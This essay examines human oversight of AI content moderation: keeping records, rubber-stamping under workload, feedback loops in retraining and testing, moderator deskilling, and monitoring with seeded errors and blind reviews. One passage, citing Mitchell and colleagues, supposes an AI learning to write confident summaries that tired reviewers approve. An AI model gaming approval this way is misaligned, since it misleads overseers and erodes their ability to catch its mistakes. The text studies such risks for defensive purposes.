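Most cases don't need an individually written reason. Software can save the content, recommendation and decision, and moderators can choose a reason for obvious spam from a menu. They could write a sentence only for bans, overrides and cases they found difficult, perhaps 12 out of 80 a day. At 20 seconds each, that would take 4 minutes. Writing a reason for all 80 would take about 27 minutes, which volunteers may not have. The written reasons would also save the forum some of that time whenever someone appealed.

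Records also contain personal data, sometimes in content that users tried to delete. Data protection law generally requires organizations to keep such data no longer than they need it. Within 60 days after closing an appeal about someone's age, for example, Discord deletes the ID they submitted. SCNX, which offers a bot for Discord servers, does not save attachments from deleted messages by default, and advises turning this feature on only if the server's policy allows it.

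How long to keep a record depends on what it is for. The content should remain available for as long as the user can appeal, because otherwise nobody can judge the case again. Under the DSA, users of larger platforms have at least six months to complain, so 45 days would be too short. After that, a forum could delete the post but keep the rule, the decision and a reason that doesn't repeat private details. If strikes expire after a year, the forum can delete the user's name from the record then. This also gives members a fresh start, which they may not get if moderators rely on memory.

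A leak could embarrass users and endanger moderators, particularly if the records show who banned whom. Moderators can use code names, keep the key elsewhere, and limit who may read old cases. They should also write only what they would be willing to show the user. "Posted the same link nine times" is safer than "obvious lunatic" and more useful to a colleague. In Europe, users can often request the data an organization holds about them, so they may read these notes even without a leak.

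One objection to relying on records is that they can turn an old mistake into a precedent. Suppose each moderator would decide a certain kind of case correctly 80% of the time. If they decide independently, two identical cases will get different outcomes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If everyone copies the first decision instead, identical cases will always get the same outcome, but there is a 20% chance that every decision will be wrong. The expected number of errors is the same either way.

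Recorded precedents at least make errors easier to correct, because a team that discovers its mistake can find every case that relied on it. Bad precedents can also persist in memory, where they are harder to trace. To avoid copying mistakes, moderators could form their own view before looking up earlier cases, and mark any decision that the team later reversed. They should also be free to depart from a precedent if they write down why.

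### Early tests for missing records

The easiest way to spot reliance on memory is to look at the questions moderators ask one another. For a week, each moderator could note whether each question asks for an opinion ("does this seem hostile to you?") or a fact ("didn't we warn her before?"). Every question about a fact suggests that the records lack the answer or make it too hard to find. This test won't work for a team whose members never ask one another questions.

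A team can test its records by having a second moderator explain past decisions from the record alone. The team picks 20 decisions at random from at least a month ago and gives each record to someone who wasn't involved. That person writes down which rule applied, which fact settled the case and what would have changed the outcome. If they have to ask a colleague or search old chats, the record fails. Even if all 20 pass, up to 14% of the forum's records could be inadequate, because at that rate a random sample of 20 would include no inadequate records about 5% of the time.

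People are good at inventing plausible explanations, which could make poor records look adequate. To check for this, someone could copy a few records and switch "keep" and "remove" in both the decision and the reason. If the second moderator finds the altered copies as convincing as the real records, the reasons contain too little about the posts. This check is untested, and the altered copies should be stored separately from the real records.

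The team could also check whether similar cases get similar outcomes by comparing pairs of posts that contain the same phrase or fall under the same rule. Suppose 9 of 30 pairs had different outcomes, and the team finds a reason in the records for 6 of those differences, such as one user's two earlier strikes. The other 3 may reflect inconsistent decisions or good reasons that nobody wrote down. Similar outcomes are weaker evidence of good records, since moderators who always follow the AI will also treat similar posts alike.

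To check how it handles repeat offenders, the team should pick, say, ten users banned for a third offense and look for both earlier strikes in the records. It should also look for users with three recorded strikes and no ban, because a team relying on memory would have missed them.

A large platform should test its rules as well as its individual decisions. It could ask several moderators to find each exception in its internal guidance, using only the tools they have during a normal shift. It could then try to list every decision from the past year to which that exception might have applied. Meta would have failed both tests at any time between 2018 and 2021, and either could have revealed the missing guidance before a user had to appeal.

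## How the three failures cause one another, and which signs come first

Meta lost its guidance in a faulty transfer, but case records can also be missing because a moderator had no time to write them. A busy moderator spends less time on each case and notices fewer problems, and approving the AI's decision usually takes less work than overriding it. A quick approval gives them little to write down, so the record shows what they decided but not why. A colleague checking the approval then has to judge the case from scratch, and one who wants to share the work can't learn from past decisions. The work stays with the same moderator, who gets busier as the forum grows.

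This cycle can start with any of the three failures. A forum without records may lose new recruits because they can learn its rules only by asking a veteran. A platform may cut its moderation team because the AI looks accurate, which leaves more cases for the remaining moderators.

Some of these links are better established than others. More cases necessarily leave less time for each, and research in other fields suggests that time pressure increases reliance on automated advice. The claim that quick approvals lead to poor records is an inference, and no study seems to have traced the whole cycle on a real forum. Two slower links are more contested. Approvals may distort the AI's training and testing, and moderators who rarely decide without the AI may lose the skill to do so.

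### Twelve weeks on an invented forum

The forum in this illustration is invented. Its only moderator works 400 minutes a day, five days a week, and always clears the queue. The forum has 100 cases a day in weeks 1–4, 200 in weeks 5–8 and 400 in weeks 9–12. The AI is wrong in 5% of cases throughout.

The catch rates come from Lijo's formula for the chance of noticing an error, with an average noticing time of 2.5 minutes. The moderator is assumed never to override a correct recommendation. The share of cases with a written reason is also an assumption, but it is plausible because writing a reason for every case, at 20 seconds each, would take 33 minutes a day at first and 133 minutes, a third of the working day, from week 9.

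| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Minutes per case | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cases with a written reason | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 55% | 33% |
| AI errors approved per day | 1 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| Overrides per day | 4 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Agreement rate | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Cases closed the same day | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Time per case changes first. It halves at the start of week 5, which the owner could predict just by counting new cases. Written reasons probably become rarer within days, since skipping them is an easy way to save time. The catch rate falls as soon as the reviews get shorter, but nobody can see that without a test. If the owner spread 20 seeded errors over week 5 and set an alarm to go off when 12 or fewer were caught, it would have about a 75% chance of going off.

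A rise in successful appeals is a late sign. Suppose half of the approved errors are wrongful removals, 40% of the affected users appeal successfully, and the owner takes three weeks to decide each appeal. The owner would reverse about one decision a week until week 7, four or five a week from week 8, and 13 in week 12. By the end of week 12, the moderator would have approved about 380 errors.

The share of cases closed the same day does not change. The number of overrides rises, so an owner who counts them might think the moderator is checking the AI more carefully.

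The agreement rate changes by only two points, but it may mislead the owner most. If the owner uses the moderator's decisions to measure the AI's accuracy, the AI's apparent error rate falls from 4% to less than 2%, although the AI has not improved. The owner might then drop a plan to recruit a second moderator. If the only moderator fell ill after week 12, a substitute would find written reasons for 800 of the latest 8,000 cases.

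A drop in time per case is the earliest sign, but short reviews can have innocent causes, so it is mainly a reason to run a seeded test.

### When approvals become training data and test labels

A platform that reuses its moderators' decisions faces separate problems in training and testing. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that users give feedback only on items a system has recommended. Adding this feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, while adding it to the test data distorts the evaluation. Similarly, if moderators mostly see posts that the AI or a user has flagged, their decisions give the AI few examples of harmful posts that nobody flagged.

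#### Training

Retraining an AI on moderators' decisions can make it better or worse. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) models a company that trains each version of its AI on decisions people made with help from the previous version. The next version gets better if people improve on the AI's recommendations and worse if they make them worse. The process settles when people no longer change the AI's overall performance, which may happen well short of the best possible result. If the company doesn't know the right answers, it can't tell whether its AI is getting better or worse.

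In the earlier example with three moderators, the AI was right 95% of the time. In the model, a new version learns to reproduce a moderator's decisions perfectly, so it would be right 98% of the time after training on A's decisions, 90.5% after B's and 95% after C's. B's overrides were random, though, so in practice the AI might not learn them.

Sühr and colleagues also had 1,408 people each solve ten puzzles with an AI's help, choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People improved on the AI's suggestions at many levels of AI performance, and the researchers estimated that with repeated retraining, results would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. But people sometimes submitted a worse answer than the AI's, even though they could easily compare the two. Moderators can't add up the value of a decision this way, so the experiment shows that improvement is possible,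 but not that it is likely in moderation.

Overall accuracy can also hide a growing bias. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), researchers retrained an image classifier 90 times on a growing dataset that included its own labels. When the model labeled 80% of the samples, average accuracy rose by 1.6%, but the classifier's tendency to label too many images as dogs grew by 0.8%. When it labeled 50%, accuracy rose more and the bias grew less. No person reviewed the model's labels, so the closest equivalent in moderation is a team that approves everything. Such a team's AI might become more accurate overall while removing more harmless jokes of one kind.

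Mitchell and colleagues suggest that training could also make bad recommendations harder to notice. If a developer treats every approval as a success, an AI system may learn to write confident summaries that tired people readily approve. They offer this as a warning about AI agents, not an experimental result. It applies most directly to moderation systems that explain each recommendation and learn from whether the moderator accepts it.

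Some evidence suggests that people resist bad labels. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians mostly recognized when the software had filled in a wrong label, although they took less initiative in adding labels themselves. The study also suggests that developers who know how often people accept wrong labels can adjust training to compensate. A platform that measures its catch rate would have part of that information. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that student annotators stayed critical of a fixed model's suggestions. According to the paper, this may not hold when a model updates as they work, because each accepted mistake can reinforce the next.

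#### Testing

Testing an AI on decisions it influenced inflates its score, as Schroeder and colleagues showed for GPT-4 and Llama. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes a different flaw. In the study, 51 high school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The AI had learned from labels in a public collection, and the researchers first scored the students against labels from that collection. By that measure, the AI's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

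The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists grade the X-rays without seeing the original labels or the AI's predictions. This panel considered 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, accuracy with AI help rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The panel isn't necessarily right, because its members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and the students were not experts. But the experiment shows that the apparent benefit of AI help can depend on who wrote the answer key. In moderation, the risk of overstating that benefit is greatest with ambiguous posts, where an AI and an answer key based on the same past decisions may share mistakes.

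A platform can avoid both problems by keeping a separate test set. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes one way to build it. The researchers hid every automated verdict from the labelers, kept the original labels when the labelers disagreed, and recorded a written reason for each final answer. A platform should also keep the test cases out of the training data.

### Do moderators lose the skill to decide alone?

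Mitchell and colleagues trace their concern about fading skills to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. If moderators do lose skill, simply hiding the AI's recommendations won't restore their earlier accuracy.

#### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known recent evidence comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, and they turned it on or off depending on the date. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after.

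The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas unaided, but there are other explanations. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

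If workload was the cause, the study would support the link between load and shorter reviews instead of the one between AI and lost skill. Data on how long doctors spent looking for growths might have helped settle this, but the researchers had none. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. A drop would be surprising if only their unaided performance had changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

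A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of them did few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

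Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference between the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may fade once people work without AI again. Most moderators are in the Polish doctors' position, since they work with AI every day and might occasionally have to decide without it.

#### Judging real and fake news

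*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to moderation. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more fakes.

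At the start of the week 4 session, before they used the chatbot, participants were only 6.8 points less accurate than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Their problem may therefore have been fatigue or short-term dependence more than a lasting loss of skill. The study had no comparison group without AI. It also doesn't show how people respond to bad advice, because the researchers had removed the items their system got wrong. The results are still a reason to test moderators' unaided judgment both early and late in a shift.

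#### What carries over to moderation

Other experiments suggest a similar effect, but most cover short periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI for 12 fraction problems and then lost access to it solved fewer problems and skipped more than other participants. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one.

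The evidence is too weak to predict how much skill a moderator will lose, or when, but it is stronger on why a platform might not notice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they later did alone. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) quotes hospital staff who worried about fading skills while their results still looked good. One administrator asked what exactly the problem was if everything looked good.

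Regular unaided practice seems a sensible precaution, particularly for new moderators who have never worked without AI. Moderators may also be able to keep using AI with less risk. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who got feedback on how they were relying on AI later did about as well alone as people who had never had AI, but no better. Nobody seems to have tried this with moderators.

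### Two monitoring schedules

These schedules combine the checks from previous sections, starting with those that give the earliest warning. The thresholds are suggestions, and a team should adjust them after a few months of ordinary results.

The first is for a forum with three volunteers and 100 cases a month:

| Check | How often and by whom | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each moderator's cases and estimate the time per case | Weekly; moderators take turns | Time per case falls by a third for two weeks, or one person decides more than half of the cases | Share the work or recruit |
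| Decide ten closed cases again, blind | Monthly; a moderator who did not decide them | The first moderator approved a clear error | Check ten more of that moderator's cases |
| Explain five old decisions from their records | Monthly; a moderator who was not involved | The records don't explain two of them | Require reasons for bans and overrides, then retest |
| Have the busiest moderator take a day off | Every three months; the other two | They can't decide a case | Share the missing knowledge or permission |

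If 5% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, ten blind reviews a month will include a wrong recommendation only about once every two months. The forum therefore has to rely mostly on the other checks, which work even when the AI is right.

The second schedule is for a large platform, with 50 moderators working on the same queue:

| Check | How often and by whom | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
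| Track time per case, adjusted for the length of posts | Daily; quality team | It falls by a quarter for a week while approvals hold steady | Reduce the quota or add staff, and run a seeded test |
| Give each moderator 20 seeded errors and 20 correct recommendations | Monthly; quality team | A moderator catches 12 or fewer errors, or overrides several correct recommendations | Repeat the test; if the result is similar, check the workload and screen, then offer rest or training |
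| Hide the recommendation in 400 random cases across the queue | Monthly; two quality reviewers judge each case blind, and a third settles disagreements | Moderators' accuracy falls by five points, or the AI makes many more errors than ordinary decisions suggest | Schedule more unaided work, or stop using ordinary decisions to test the AI |
| Explain 20 old decisions, and list who can handle each language and type of case | Every three months; moderators from another team | The records don't explain two decisions, or only one person can handle some cases | Improve the records, or train a second person |

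The 400 cases show both how often the AI is wrong and how well moderators decide without it. If moderators' true accuracy stayed at 90%, their measured accuracy would fall by five points or more from one month to the next only about 1% of the time. Half of the 400 cases should come early in a shift and half late.

#### Why moderators can't be the only ones to check themselves

Moderators who check their own decisions will probably repeat any misreading of a rule. They may also remember the cases, recognize any test they prepared, or skip the check during the busy weeks when it matters most. If they leave, both the moderation and the checking stop.

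People may not notice their own decline. In the study by Rani and colleagues, 18 of the 67 participants started out skeptical of the chatbot but came to trust it, often saying it had taught them to spot false information. Over the same period, the group's unaided accuracy after using the chatbot fell. Mitchell and colleagues note that outside audits and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgment is getting worse, because they don't depend on it. They also recommend that nobody oversee an AI if they benefit when its output is approved. By the same logic, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing the queue quickly shouldn't run these audits and tests.

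Someone who moderates alone could exchange ten cases a month with a moderator from a similar forum, after removing usernames and private details. The other moderator won't know all the local customs, but they can judge whether a written reason makes sense.

### Cost and surveillance

Monitoring takes a larger share of moderation time on a small forum than on a large platform. If a case takes 4 minutes, the three volunteers spend 400 minutes a month on moderation. The weekly counts, ten blind reviews and five record checks would add about an hour, or 15%. On the platform, the seeded cases take each moderator about 32 minutes a month at 48 seconds each. The blind reviews add roughly 17 minutes of reviewers' time per moderator, if each judgment takes a minute and the reviewers disagree on 15% of cases. The total equals about 0.5% of a moderator's working time, not counting the work of preparing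 the seeded cases. A forum that can't spare an hour could keep only the weekly count and the planned day off.

Acting on the results usually takes more work than running the checks. In the twelve-week example, the seeded test in week 5 would take the moderator 40 minutes. If the owner responded to the alarm by adding an equally fast second moderator from week 7, the forum would approve about 265 errors over the twelve weeks instead of 380. But the owner would have to find someone willing to work another 400 minutes a day. An owner who can't do that could narrow the rules, limit new posts, or tell users that software alone decides some cases.

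The risk that an employer will misuse data about individual moderators is harder to address. Reporting only team averages would protect moderators but could hide serious problems. If nine moderators catch 80% of errors and a tenth catches 30%, the average is still 75%. A reasonable compromise is to report time per case only for the team and to share individual seeded results only with the moderator and the quality team. The platform could delete those results after a few months and agree not to use them in decisions about pay or dismissal. None of these checks requires recording screens or keystrokes.

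Monitoring meant to detect rubber-stamping can also encourage it. Allan Tucker, another AI professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that agreeing with an AI may seem less risky than having to defend overruling it. Managers should therefore ask moderators to explain a random sample of approvals as well as overrides.

Moderators may accept checks more readily if the results improve their work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses, and wanted to discuss their work with colleagues. The workshops were small and did not involve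 moderators, but they suggest that when a moderator does poorly on a test, the platform should reconsider the quota and the choice of cases before blaming the moderator.
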